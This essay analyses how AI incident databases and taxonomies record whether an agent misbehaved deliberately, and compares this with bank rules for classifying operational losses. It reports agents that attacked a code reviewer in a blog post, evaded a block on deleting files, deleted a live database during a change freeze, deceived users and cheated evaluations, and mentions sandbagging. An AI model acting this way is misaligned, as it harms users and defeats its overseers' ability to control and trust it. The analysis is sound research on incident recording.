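The titles of subdomains 7.1 and 7.3 differ much more than their definitions do. The Antigravity agent that wiped a user's drive acted in conflict with that user's goals, so it meets the main clause of 7.1, although the classifier filed it under 7.3. The agent that got around a block on deleting files did not perform reliably, so it meets the main clause of 7.3. An attack on a volunteer who turned down some code is both a breach of ethical standards and a failure in an area that requires moral reasoning. Only the words "its own goals" in the title of 7.1 separate the two subdomains, and the definition does not explain how to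 recognize such a goal.

Of the 988 incidents with MIT labels on that page, 261 are in the AI safety domain, and 253 of those are in 7.3. The other eight are spread across 7.1 and the subdomains for dangerous capabilities, lack of transparency, and AI welfare. Most of the 253 probably are failures of capability, since many involve cars, face recognition or older chatbots. But the public reports behind them seldom contain anything that would justify 7.1, so the small number in 7.1 doesn't show that the conduct it describes is rare.

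No subdomain covers operational faults. If an agent deletes a database because someone gave it the wrong permission, an annotator can file the incident under 7.3, which is for failures of the system's reliability, or 2.2, which is for security vulnerabilities and attacks.

### Whose intent

MIT's causal taxonomy has three fields: entity (whether the main cause is AI, human or other), timing (before or after deployment) and intent. Intent is whether the harm was an expected or unexpected outcome "from pursuing a goal", but the definition doesn't specify whose goal. An annotator could therefore defend either label for the damage to Shambaugh's reputation. It was a foreseeable result of the agent's attempt to shame him into accepting its code, but an unexpected result of pursuing the operator's stated aim, which was to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source science.

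CSET's schemes avoid this ambiguity by counting only human intent. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page describes an early version with a field for "probable level of intent". An incident was "deliberate or expected" if the system acted more or less as someone responsible for it expected, and an "accident" if the system caused harm by acting unexpectedly. Harm from a model that secretly worked against its developer would therefore count as an accident. CSET's annotators labeled 72 incidents as accidents, 24 as unclear and 4 as deliberate or expected. In the later version, described on the database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, annotators record whether people "intentionally developed or deployed" the AI to cause the harm.

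*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a more recent study by a CSET researcher, follows the same rule. It sorts a random sample of 200 incidents from the archive by six mechanisms. The three intentional ones are systems built to harm, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The three unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and harm from putting a working system in the wrong setting. Chatbots that threatened their users appear under AI failures. Hoffmann concedes that intent is a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard in the middle, but the negligence is that of developers and deployers. Hoffmann treats doubtful cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary.

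The MIT AI Risk Repository runs a tracker that uses a language model to apply MIT's taxonomies to the archive's incidents. It lists about half of them as "intentionally caused", which someone worried about scheming could easily misread as alarming news about AI. The share is somewhat lower in the archive's own copy of the labels, at 416 of 988 incidents, or 42 percent. That copy also gives totals by domain, which help to show what "intentionally" covers.

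Human misuse accounts for most of the incidents labeled intentional. The domain for malicious actors and misuse contains 283 incidents, mainly fraud and scams (193) and disinformation or surveillance (84). Its definitions all describe people using AI to do harm, so nearly all of these incidents should carry the intentional label. If all of them do, they make up 68 percent of the intentional incidents. The tracker also lists deepfake video generation as the most common purpose of the systems involved, which is consistent with this. The other 133 or so intentional incidents would then be in other domains, and the published totals do not show who intended the harm in those. At most eight incidents can be in category 7.1, AI systems pursuing their own goals, so that category accounts for less than 2 percent of the intentional labels as this classifier sorts them.

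Most incidents labeled both "AI" and "intentional" are not deliberate AI misbehavior, so filtering for those labels doesn't isolate it. Only 289 incidents have a human or "other" as the entity, so at least 127 of the 416 intentional ones must have the AI as the entity. The classifier put at most eight of those under 7.1. This is probably because the entity definition counts "generating harmful content" as an action of the AI, so a deepfake ordered by a scammer can be recorded with the AI as its cause and the scammer's purpose as its intent.

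### Known and potential causes

GMF handles doubt about causes better than the MIT labels do. Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, start from the fact that outsiders seldom know exactly why a system failed. An annotator records what the system was for, then how it worked, then what went wrong technically. Each label is marked "known" (almost certain) or "potential" (probable). The annotator also attaches the supporting passages from news reports and a written explanation.

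The worked example is an arrest in Israel. A Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic, Facebook's software translated it as "attack them", and police detained him. The system's goal, translation, is clear from the reports. The annotator then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal, such as gender bias in Google Translate, and uses those and expert knowledge to infer the method (a neural network) and the likely failures (biased and limited training data). In a trial on 41 incidents, annotators assigned each one an average of 3.78 technical failures. Slightly more than half of all labels were only "potential", which is appropriate given how little technical detail news reports contain.

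An investigator could borrow this system for the question of motive, but GMF has two limits. First, it covers technical failures, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, notes that this excludes incidents where nothing malfunctioned, such as deepfakes. Whether an agent that writes an effective attack on a critic has malfunctioned is debatable. Second, although the list of failures is open and an annotator could add one for conflicting goals, the most common entries, according to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, are failures such as poor generalization, unsafe access and lack of transparency. Annotators consult earlier records to label new ones, so a cause that is missing from the old records is likely to stay missing.

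The other limit is that "potential" still means more likely than not, or close to it. Shambaugh gave a 75 percent chance that the post was undirected and a 20 percent chance that an operator ordered it. Only the first would qualify, so the record would omit the second, which a careful reader would want to know about.

### Schemes built for agents

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a registry built to record what general archives leave out: how much the agent did by itself, what triggered the event and which safeguards were in place. By September 2026 the registry had 487 records. Each one needs a source that the curators could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation establishing the event. Each record also has one of four causal roles: the agent acted, the AI was the target, a person acted on the AI's output, or someone merely elicited a response. The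 113 records whose role is disputable carry a flag.

The registry also separates events by how they became public. One class, "safety failure", is reserved for events that no adversary triggered, and it has 92 records. This helps by excluding attacks, but it does not separate deliberate misbehavior from ordinary failure. The drive wipe and the blocked deletion would both be safety failures in which the agent acted. So, presumably, is the registry's case of a coding agent at the software company Replit that deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to leave it alone. The required fields cover how independently the agent acted and whether anyone suffered real harm, but not whether the agent lost track of the instructions or disregarded them.

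A set of codes from OWASP, a software security organization, comes closer. It classifies unsafe use of a legitimate tool within an agent's privileges as tool misuse, and harmful or deceptive behavior outside the agent's authorized scope as "Rogue Agents". By those definitions, the drive wipe is probably tool misuse and the blocked deletion is probably rogue conduct, which is the distinction an investigator wants. However, the classification depends on whether the agent exceeded its authority, and an agent can do that by forgetting a rule. "Rogue Agents" also includes agents that an adversary operates, so the code can apply even when the agent is only obeying a hostile person.

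Many fields are empty because the public sources do not cover them. Kumar and colleagues could not find out how safeguards performed in 390 of the 487 cases, and the level of tool access is unknown in all of them. Someone would need this information to establish an operational fault.

METR's catalog covers incidents in which an agent clearly went against the user's intention, whether or not they caused harm. It leaves out tests designed to elicit misbehavior. METR scores each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent "knowingly" went beyond its scope, and for deception. Both scores have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involve both overreach and deception, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely.

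These scores describe deliberate misbehavior in more detail than the other schemes do. But METR adds a case to the catalog only after deciding that the agent acted knowingly, so the catalog has no capability errors for comparison, and readers can't see which doubtful cases METR rejected. METR also found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own evaluations but included only the 18 incidents from them that it considered most interesting.

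The OECD monitor is the least useful for telling deliberate misbehavior apart from ordinary failure. Kumar and colleagues list its main fields as harm, severity, stakeholders and geography, none of which covers an incident's cause.

### One event, eight codings

The AI Incident Database records the matplotlib post as *Incident 1373*. In June 2026, the incident's page showed no labels from any of the taxonomies the database hosts. The codings below therefore come from applying each scheme's published definitions to the event, except in the first row, which gives the actual record.

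| Scheme | Coding of the matplotlib post | Where the label is forced, missing or lost | Effect of the operator's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, core record | Alleged harm to Shambaugh and others; the deployers are an unknown person and the agent itself | Missing: no field for cause | Attached as a source; description unchanged |
| CSET harm taxonomy | Not built or deployed to harm; no human oversight at the time | Lost: any aim of the agent's own | Changes the answer only if the operator wanted an attack |
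| GMF | Perhaps "unsafe exposure or access", as a potential failure | Forced: a technical failure or nothing | The soul document could support a label |
| MIT causal taxonomy | AI; after deployment; intentional or unintentional | Forced: one intent, with no rule on whose | Becomes human and intentional if the operator ordered the post |
| MIT domain taxonomy | 7.1, 7.3 or 1.2 (toxic content) | Forced: one subdomain | Could become 4.3 (targeted manipulation) if the operator ordered it |
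| OECD monitor | An incident if the post violated Shambaugh's rights; otherwise a hazard at most | Missing: no field for cause | None |
| Agent Incident Registry | Agent acted (debatable); safety failure; fully autonomous; "Rogue Agents" | Lost: "Rogue Agents" fits a directed attack too | No longer a safety failure if the operator ordered the post |
| METR's catalog | Not included | Missing: the agent must clearly defy its user | "Respond how you want" makes inclusion harder |

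The registry comes closest to what the evidence supports, because it can record that the agent acted, that this is open to dispute, and that no adversary is known. Kumar and colleagues mention "uncommanded publication" among the documented failures without an adversary. In the MIT scheme, the same facts can be coded as "AI, unintentional, 7.3" or "AI, intentional, 7.1", depending on which person or system does the coding. A reader would take the first to mean a bug and the second to mean an AI pursuing its own goals.

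The operator's account changes fewer codings than one might expect. It matters most in schemes that name the responsible party, and even there it only supports the reading that most people had already adopted. Shambaugh had already set out the same two main possibilities in an earlier post, that a human prompted the behavior or that it emerged from the soul document. The operator's account added the document itself and the instructions, which are the best evidence of why the agent behaved as it did. Only GMF and the registry require annotators to link a record to supporting passages, and only GMF links those passages to a cause.

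### Design faults

Critics complain that a record in an incident archive can hold only one cause, which is true mainly of the MIT labels. The MIT counts for entity and for intent each total 988, so every incident has one label of each kind. Hoffmann, by contrast, let several mechanisms apply to one incident, and the registry's records average just over two OWASP codes each. The MIT labels matter more than the others because a machine can apply them to new incidents with little effort. CSET annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped, so it has not coded the agent incidents that have appeared since.

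Some classifications still require harm, including the OECD monitor's "incident" category. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page defines AI harm by four elements: (1) an entity that experienced (2) a harm event or issue that (3) can be directly linked to the behavior of (4) an AI system. CSET's annotators also coded incidents that lacked one of these elements, but marked them as outside the definition. METR and the registry don't require harm, and 303 of the registry's 487 records involve no realized harm. Almost all of those 303 are security flaws that researchers disclosed or demonstrated. Only 5 of the 92 safety failures involved no realized harm. This is probably because people don't publish the cases where nothing happened, since it is hard to believe that agents that go wrong unprompted nearly always hurt someone. Dropping the harm requirement has therefore so far brought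 in few of the near misses that would reveal deliberate misbehavior early.

The archives also depend on what journalists and companies choose to publish. Hoffmann warns that the AI Incident Database overrepresents events that grab attention. Press reports can also be wrong. Ars Technica's article on the matplotlib case attributed quotations to Shambaugh that an AI had made up. Ars Technica admitted this and retracted the article. The retraction is now one of six reports attached to the incident, and the archive opened a separate record for the fabricated quotations. METR doesn't rely on press reports, but 21 of its 44 incidents come from Anthropic's own safety documents and 3 from an OpenAI post, so a developer that publishes less will look better. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source and still caution that a quotation proves only that someone made a claim.

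No scheme has a field for the type of evidence behind a causal finding, such as a log, a chain of thought, a rerun or an operator's statement. GMF's passages and explanations come nearest. The registry rates records as high or medium confidence, but the rating reflects the quality of the source, and even an excellent source can lack information about motive. The MIT tracker gives users of the MIT AI Risk Repository a confidence level for each classification, which reflects how sure the classifier is of the label. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that the AI Incident Database's core editing method does not explicitly deal with uncertainty about causes. They add that even developers sometimes lack the facts, because nobody kept the logs or someone destroyed them. In those cases, a blank evidence field would at least show readers that the evidence is missing.

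Incident pages in the AI Incident Database link to a history of changes, so the complaint that records have no revision history is largely out of date. The registry's curators correct records in place, note where each correction came from and review the collection every week, but nothing requires them to reopen a finding about cause when new evidence arrives. In June 2026, four months after the operator's statement, the description of the matplotlib incident still read that the operator "and underlying model were not identified". That is literally true, since the operator never gave a name, but the description does not mention the soul document or the operator's denial, and a reader has to open the last of the six reports to learn of either.

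## How banks file losses that sit between two categories

Banks also have to file losses whose cause is in doubt, and since the early 2000s they have followed written international rules for doing so. A borrower who forged a payslip and a borrower who lost a job can both leave the bank with an unpaid loan. If the forgery caused the loss, it is a boundary loss, meaning one that has an operational cause, such as fraud, but shows up as a credit or market loss. A bank may count such a loss in only one place, but regulators have sometimes also required a boundary flag, which marks the record as bearing on a second category. A similar flag would suit the matplotlib post, which still has several plausible explanations.

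### Three risks and one bad loan

Credit risk is the risk that a borrower or trading partner will not pay. Market risk is the risk that prices will move against the bank. Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed or inadequate processes, people and systems, or from outside events. Regulators require banks to hold capital, money from shareholders that can absorb losses, against all three. How a bank categorizes a loss can therefore change how much capital it must hold.

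These definitions overlap because credit and market risk are defined by how the money was lost, while operational risk is defined by what went wrong. Suppose a bank lends €50,000 to someone who forged a payslip, and the payments stop after eight months. The bank's system marks the loan as overdue and then as in default, the collections staff get no answer, and the bank writes the loan off. It would do the same with an honest borrower who had lost a job. The evidence of forgery is in the application file, which the collections staff have little reason to reopen. Even if they find it, they can't be sure that the borrower never meant to repay, because some people inflate their income, intend to pay, and then lose their job.

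The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international banking standards, faced this problem when it first planned a capital charge for operational risk. Its *QIS 2* (2001), a survey of bank losses, acknowledged that some losses recorded as credit or market losses belonged under operational risk. The survey asked banks to report every operational loss, even one they had already counted elsewhere, and to estimate how much of it they had counted twice. The committee wanted a "clean" database that would show the size of the overlap.

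The survey also dealt with losses that have an operational cause but whose size depends on market prices. If a computer fault stops trading and a position loses value in the meantime, the loss from closing that position is attributed to the fault. Market prices determined how much the bank lost, but the bank could have traded if the computer had worked.

### Intent already divides the event types

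The Basel Committee sorts operational losses into seven event types. The current list is in *OPE25 Standardised approach*, the Committee's rulebook chapter on operational risk capital.

| Event type | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Acts intended to defraud, take property or get around rules, involving at least one insider | Intentional mismarking of a position; embezzlement |
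| External fraud | Acts by a third party intended to defraud, take property or get around the law | Forgery; hacking damage |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | Breaches of employment, health or safety rules, and discrimination | Disputes over pay or dismissal |
| Clients, products and business practices | Unintentional or negligent failures toward clients, and flawed products | Unsuitable advice; model errors |
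| Damage to physical assets | Disasters and other destructive events | Earthquakes; vandalism |
| Business disruption and system failures | Breakdowns of systems or services | Software failures; power cuts |
| Execution, delivery and process management | Failed processing, and trouble with trading partners and vendors | Data entry errors; missed deadlines |

Marking a position means recording its current value. If a trader records €105 million for a position worth €100 million, the accounts are wrong by €5 million whatever the reason. Any resulting loss is internal fraud if the trader did it on purpose, and an execution failure if the trader mistyped the figure. The Basel list has "intentional" in brackets after both mismarking and unreported transactions, because neither act is necessarily fraud without intent.

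The list is less consistent about intent elsewhere. The definition of the clients category covers "unintentional or negligent" failures, yet its examples include market manipulation and money laundering, which are usually deliberate. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), which contains the EU's new loss taxonomy, removes those two adjectives and defines the category as covering losses "other than fraud". It normally places tax evasion under breaches of regulation, but a bank that consciously broke the tax rules must file the loss as internal fraud.

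The EU's definition of internal fraud is also narrower than the Basel one. Basel includes acts intended to circumvent company policy. The European Commission mentions only acts intended to defraud and misappropriate property, though it separately lists rogue trading as an example. The difference would matter for a case like the blocked deletion, in which an agent got around a restriction but stole nothing. A bank employee who did this could meet the Basel definition but not the EU one.

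Neither version has an obvious category for an AI agent that deliberately evades a control. Internal fraud requires an "internal party", which the EU rules define as a party with a direct relationship to the bank or one for which the bank is jointly liable. Applying that definition to software would be a stretch. The EU taxonomy does mention AI under "model methodology", where an error caused by AI could count as model risk. A bank would probably have to file a loss from the agent's evasion as a model error or a system failure.

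Both lists also lack a category for unknown intent. The EU's categories are meant to cover every operational loss without overlapping, and they include no leftover category. If an event fits several categories, the bank must choose the "most relevant" one. That rule works when the facts are clear, but it doesn't help a bank that has found a wrong valuation and doesn't yet know whether the trader lied.

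### Basel II: credit for capital, flagged as operational

Basel II, the international agreement that the Basel Committee issued in 2004 and consolidated in 2006, contained the first full set of boundary rules. They are in paragraph 673 of the text published by the BIS, the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee. A bank with a boundary loss had to go through roughly these steps:

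1. Decide whether the loss had an operational cause, such as fraud or a processing failure.
2. If it was related to credit risk and banks had historically kept such losses in their credit databases, count it as credit risk when calculating capital.
3. If it was material, also record it in the internal operational risk database, with a separate flag.
4. If it was related to market risk instead, count it as operational risk when calculating capital.

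The example for step 2 is a failure to manage collateral. Suppose a bank lends against a house but never registers its claim on the property, so it can't seize the house when the borrower defaults. The default is an ordinary credit event, but the bank loses much more than it should have because of its own mistake. Under Basel II, banks counted such a loss as a credit loss for capital purposes but flagged it so that their operational risk managers would know about the unregistered claim.

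Step 2 relied on history rather than on which cause mattered more, for a practical reason. Banks already used their credit databases to estimate how often loans go bad, so those estimates included some fraud. If a bank moved the fraud into operational risk and didn't change its old estimates, it would hold capital against the same losses twice.

Market losses were treated the opposite way, probably for a similar reason. Banks estimated market risk from price movements applied to the positions they knew about. That calculation wouldn't include a rogue trader's hidden position or a mistyped order, so it made sense for the operational charge to cover the resulting losses.

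### The current rules drop the flag

The Basel Committee's current chapter, which took effect in January 2023, replaced the appeal to history with a more direct test. A bank leaves a credit-related operational loss out of its operational loss data if the loss is already accounted for in its credit risk-weighted assets, and includes it otherwise. These assets are the bank's loans and other credit exposures, adjusted so that riskier ones count for more, and they determine how much capital the bank needs for credit risk. Operational losses related to market risk still count as operational.

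The bank includes an event once the net loss reaches €20,000, though national supervisors can raise this threshold to €100,000 when larger banks calculate their average losses. It subtracts recoveries, such as insurance payments, only after the money has arrived. Losses with a common root cause form one event, so a data breach that leads to fraud against a thousand customers counts once. The bank also records when the event happened, when it found out and when the loss reached its accounts, along with a description of the causes, which must be more detailed for larger losses.

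The new test is easier to apply than the old one, but the chapter no longer requires the flag. Under Basel II, a bank that treated a material fraud as credit risk still had to record it in its operational database. Now the bank must keep such a fraud out of its operational loss data, though it can still flag it for its own use. If it doesn't, anyone who counts frauds from the operational data will miss every fraud that the credit calculation already covers.

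### The European flags

The EU's new taxonomy, drafted by the European Banking Authority (EBA), brings flags back in a different form, as "attributes". Each loss has one event type and one narrower category within it, but it can have any number of attributes. According to the EBA's *Final Report on Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on Operational Risk Losses Mandates* (2025), banks had increasingly used such flags for patterns that event types did not capture well. Because a cyberattack can lead to losses of many types, the EBA removed a planned category for cyber losses and made cyber risk an attribute instead.

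Two attributes concern boundary losses. The credit risk attribute covers fraud by borrowers, identity theft, unenforceable contracts and failed collateral, but only when the loss isn't accounted for in credit risk-weighted assets. The market risk attribute covers events such as mistyped orders, secret positions that exceed a trader's limits, and system failures that stop a bank from closing a position. The table shows how each set of rules treats the same events.

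| Event | Basel II | Current Basel rules | EU attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged payslip, loss already in credit risk-weighted assets | Credit for capital; flagged as operational if material | Left out of operational data | None |
| Forged payslip, loss not in credit risk-weighted assets | Credit, if banks had historically recorded it there | Operational | Credit risk |
| Trader secretly exceeds limits and loses money | Operational | Operational | Market risk |
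| Trader enters the wrong amount and loses money | Operational | Operational | Market risk |
| Authorized position falls in price | Market | Market | None |

The EU rules have banks flag credit-related losses among those counted as operational, whereas Basel II had them flag operational causes among losses counted as credit. Fraud that stays in the credit figures doesn't get a flag under the EU rules either.

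The EBA also considered adding the cause of a loss as a separate dimension but decided against it, reasoning that the event types, detailed categories and attributes already give banks and supervisors enough detail to identify the main causes. That may be reasonable for a bank, where "fat-finger" error and rogue trading are separate categories that imply a cause. It would be a poor model for AI incidents, because an event type such as "agent deleted files" doesn't indicate the cause.

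The Commission adopted the rules on May 28, 2026, and they entered into force on September 23, according to A&O Shearman's *Final technical standards on operational risk calculation and reporting under CRR3* (2026). Banks must supply event types for losses going back to 2016. They need only supply historical data on the detailed categories and attributes on a best-effort or voluntary basis, for at least 2025, so it will be years before anyone can use the flags to study trends. Banks also need shared definitions to pool their loss data, because a pooled count means little if each bank draws the boundary in a different place.

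### What the label costs

Under the full Basel formula, filing a large fraud as operational raises a bank's capital requirement for years. The calculation starts from the business indicator, a measure of the bank's size based on its income, expenses and assets. The bank multiplies this by 12 percent for the first €1 billion, 15 percent for the next €29 billion and 18 percent above that. The result is the business indicator component, or BIC. The bank then adjusts it for its own record of losses:

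capital = BIC × ILM

ILM = ln(e − 1 + (LC / BIC)^0.8)

ILM is the internal loss multiplier, ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. LC, the loss component, is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over the past ten years. When LC equals BIC, the ILM is ln(e), or 1, so a bank with typical losses for its size holds capital equal to its BIC. The exponent and the logarithm dampen the effect of very large losses.

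For example, a bank might have a BIC of €1,000 million, which corresponds to a business indicator of about €6.9 billion, and operational losses that average €60 million a year. If it then discovers a €200 million fraud in its loan book, and the loss belongs in the operational data, the ten-year average rises by €20 million.

| How the bank files the €200m fraud | Average annual loss | Loss component | Multiplier | Capital | Capital if the multiplier is fixed at 1 |
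|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit loss | €60m | €900m | 0.970 | €970m | €1,000m |
| Operational loss, half recovered | €70m | €1,050m | 1.015 | €1,015m | €1,000m |
| Operational loss, nothing recovered | €80m | €1,200m | 1.056 | €1,056m | €1,000m |

Moving the whole fraud from credit to operational risk raises the capital requirement by about €86 million. The bank's shareholders have to provide this money, though the bank doesn't lose it. If they expect a 10 percent return, the operational label costs the bank a little under €9 million a year for as long as the event stays in the ten-year window. That is small next to the fraud, but enough to make a finance department care which label is used. Under the credit label, a bank that estimates credit risk from its own default data may also need more capital after a large write-off.

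In many places the multiplier no longer matters, because the Basel Committee lets national supervisors fix it at 1 for all banks, as the EU has done. The last column of the table then applies, and the multiplier stays at 1 whichever label the fraud gets. The fraud can still have a smaller effect on capital in the EU, which counts operational losses as "other operating expenses" that can feed into the business indicator. Averaged over three years, a €200 million loss could add about €67 million to the indicator and €10 million to this bank's capital, but only if those expenses exceed the matching income.

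Banks must keep the loss data even where the multiplier is fixed. Under the Basel rules, banks with a business indicator above €1 billion must also publish ten years of annual losses. Recording a fraud loss as a credit loss therefore still lowers the operational loss figures that investors and supervisors can see.

The United States is moving the same way. In March 2026 the three federal banking regulators, the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC, proposed removing banks' internal models for credit and operational risk (*Regulatory Capital Rule*, 2026). For the largest banks, operational risk-weighted assets would equal 12.5 times the BIC, according to Holland & Knight (2026), so there would be no loss multiplier. A 2023 proposal had included a multiplier that could raise capital but never lower it. The new proposal would still require banks to collect and report operational losses through a function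 independent of the business lines, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration*. Comments closed on June 18, and Mayer Brown expected a final rule later in the year (*US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements*, 2026).

Fixing the multiplier removes most of the reward for choosing a convenient label and one of the reasons for a supervisor to check the label closely. I expect the data to become less biased but less carefully audited, though it is too early to tell.

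### A fraud that nobody reports

Synthetic identity fraud shows how deception can stay in the wrong category for years. The fraudster invents a person, often by combining a real Social Security number with a made-up name and date of birth. The number may belong to a child, who won't apply for credit for years. The Federal Reserve described the usual pattern in its 2019 paper *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System*. The fraudster applies for credit as the invented person and is probably refused, but the application can create a credit file. Once a later application succeeds, the fraudster pays on time for months or years, gets higher credit limits, then borrows as much as possible and disappears.

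To the lender, this looks like a good customer who suddenly stopped paying. Lenders usually discover ordinary identity theft because a real person sees an unfamiliar debt and complains. Here the borrower does not exist, and the child whose number was used may not find out until adulthood. The lender calls a disconnected phone, waits the usual number of days and writes the balance off as a credit loss.

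The Federal Reserve cited an estimate by the consulting firm Auriemma that synthetic identities cost US lenders $6 billion in 2016 and made up as much as 20 percent of their credit losses. The estimate is rough because analysts have to guess how many ordinary-looking defaults were frauds. Lenders also defined synthetic identity fraud in different ways. In 2021 an industry group convened by the Federal Reserve published a common definition, which covers combining personal information to fabricate a person or entity for dishonest gain.

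A false identity does not prove that the borrower planned to default. The Federal Reserve noted that some people use one to escape a bad credit history or to get services they could not otherwise get, and some of them presumably intend to pay. To tell these cases apart, a lender has to look beyond the account, and can check whether several borrowers share a phone number or address, whether the name matches the Social Security number, and whether the person appears in any record besides a credit file.

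The boundary rules don't clearly classify fraud by synthetic borrowers either. When US regulators adopted Basel II in 2007, they treated credit card fraud by a third party with no contract, such as an identity thief, as an operational loss. They kept other card fraud losses in credit risk. A synthetic borrower does have a contract with the bank, but in the name of someone who does not exist. The EU taxonomy has separate categories for fraud by clients and by non-clients, and it is also unclear which of these applies to a synthetic borrower.

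Sandbagging by an AI model is also hard to find because no victim reports it. If investigators examine only complaints, they will find the clumsy deceptions and file the successful ones as capability errors. Lenders found synthetic identities by reviewing defaults that nobody had disputed. Developers could similarly review a random sample of failures filed as ordinary.

### Three disputes about the label

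In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale announced that one trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had lost it €4.9 billion. He had built positions of roughly €50 billion in stock-index futures and hidden them behind fictitious trades. The bank discovered the positions and closed them over three days while markets were falling.

The bank called it fraud from the start. Kerviel admitted to the fake trades but said his managers had known about them and ignored them as long as he made money. He also blamed the size of the loss on how hurriedly the bank sold his positions. This second argument makes little difference under the Basel rules, because the loss from closing an unauthorized position counts as part of the operational event, as it would after a computer fault.

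The date of the loss was also in dispute. At the end of 2007, Kerviel's hidden positions were about €1.5 billion in profit. Closing them in January 2008 cost €6.4 billion. Normal accounting would have put the gain in 2007 and the loss in 2008. Société Générale recorded both in 2007, relying on a rarely used exception that lets a company depart from accounting standards when following them would mislead readers. Its auditors accepted this, but some accounting experts objected that the bank was using the exception to keep the loss out of its 2008 results.

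The courts settled the question of intent, convicting Kerviel in 2010 of breach of trust, forgery and entering false data. They also ordered him to repay the full €4.9 billion. France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2014 but sent the damages back for review, and in 2016 an appeals court cut them to €1 million because the bank's weak controls had contributed so much to the loss. "Internal fraud" was still the correct event type, but it didn't fully describe the cause. Similarly, when an AI agent deliberately exceeds its permissions and the operator's weak controls make that possible, the incident record would need to show both causes.

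JPMorgan's "London Whale" loss was harder to categorize. In 2012 the bank's Chief Investment Office lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. The bank had authorized the traders to build the portfolio, which points to market risk. But the office had repeatedly broken its risk limits, a new risk model contained a spreadsheet error, and traders had valued positions too favorably as the losses grew. JPMorgan restated its first-quarter results, reducing net income by $459 million.

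JPMorgan's executives had presented the portfolio as a hedge against other risks, but a US Senate subcommittee concluded in 2013 that it was a high-risk bet. The bank later said that some traders might have been trying to hide the full losses, and prosecutors charged two of them with fraud. Regulators fined the bank about $920 million over its controls and disclosures, so they did not have to decide what each trader had intended. In 2017 prosecutors dropped the charges because they no longer thought they could rely on their main witness, so no court decided whether the mismarking was intentional.

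A single event type can't describe this loss well. Most of the $6.2 billion came from price movements, and the mismarking mainly concealed existing losses, though it may have delayed the decision to stop. Labeling the whole amount as internal fraud would greatly overstate what the alleged fraud had cost, while labeling it all as market loss would leave the mismarking out of the operational data. It is sensible to divide the amount where possible and flag the connection.

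The disputes over mortgage repurchases after the 2008 financial crisis involved far more cases. US banks had sold home loans to investors, including the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and promised that the loans met certain standards. When borrowers defaulted, the buyers searched the loan files for evidence that the loans hadn't met those standards, such as overstated incomes, and demanded that the banks buy them back. The buyers blamed the losses on breach of contract, which would make the bank pay. The banks often replied that falling house prices and unemployment had caused the defaults, which would leave the buyer with the loss.

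Both explanations could be true of the same loan. Who paid depended on contracts, court rulings and settlements, usually covering thousands of loans at once. In January 2013, for instance, Bank of America agreed to pay Fannie Mae about $3.6 billion and to buy back loans for about $6.75 billion, without anyone establishing why each borrower had defaulted. In its stress tests around this time, the Federal Reserve subtracted repurchase costs from bank revenue, as it did with operational losses, rather than counting them as ordinary loan losses.

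Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac then adopted a rule of thumb for newer loans. Once a borrower had made 36 monthly payments on time, the companies would generally stop demanding repurchase over defects in the original file, with exceptions for matters such as fraud. If a loan fails after three years of on-time payments, an honest mistake on the application probably wasn't the cause. But those payments are fairly weak evidence against fraud, because a patient fraudster pays on time to look reliable. Similarly, an AI agent's long record of good behavior is better evidence of its competence than of what it would do when it had a reason to misbehave.

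### Moving a loss or taking it out

The Basel Committee allows a bank to remove a loss from its operational data only with its supervisor's approval, and says that this should be rare. The bank must show that the loss is no longer relevant to its risks, and the supervisor considers whether the same cause could produce a loss elsewhere in the bank. The supervisor also sets a minimum size for losses that can be removed, for example 5 percent of average annual losses, and a minimum time they must first stay in the data, for example three years. The minimum time does not apply to losses from a business that the bank has sold. The bank must publish the number and total amount of the losses it removes.

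The €200 million fraud in the example would easily meet the size condition, but it would probably fail the relevance test if the bank still made the same kind of loan with the same checks. A bank can't remove the event just by saying that the responsible employee has left.

The rules on moving a loss between categories are looser. The current chapter has no separate approval process for reclassifying a loss from operational to credit risk. The bank needs documented criteria for assigning event types, an independent review of whether its loss data are complete and accurate, and regular audits of its procedures. A supervisor can ask to see how it sorted past losses. In August 2026 the EBA began consulting on more detailed requirements for governance, validation and audit, as A&O Shearman's *EBA consults on RTS on operational risk management framework* (2026) describes. Still, a bank that wants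 to remove a fraud from its operational figures may find it easier to argue that the credit calculation already covers the loss than to ask for an exclusion.

The exclusion rule is the more useful one to copy for AI incident records. A developer that has retrained a model may want to exclude the model's old incidents as no longer relevant. Under the banking rule, the developer would have to show that the cause couldn't recur in its other models and publish how many records it had excluded.

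### Where the comparison fails

The amount of a bank loss determines whether the event enters the data, how much detail the bank must record and how much capital it needs. Many AI incidents have no natural price. Nobody can say what the matplotlib post cost Shambaugh in euros, and an agent that tries to get around a restriction and fails may cause no financial loss.

Loss data also omit misconduct that happens to make money. At the end of 2007, Kerviel was hiding enormous unauthorized positions that were in profit, so a database of losses would have contained nothing about them. Three weeks later, the bank discovered the largest trading fraud in its history. To give early warning of deliberate misbehavior, an archive should therefore record forbidden acts even when they cause no harm, which the banking rules do not require.

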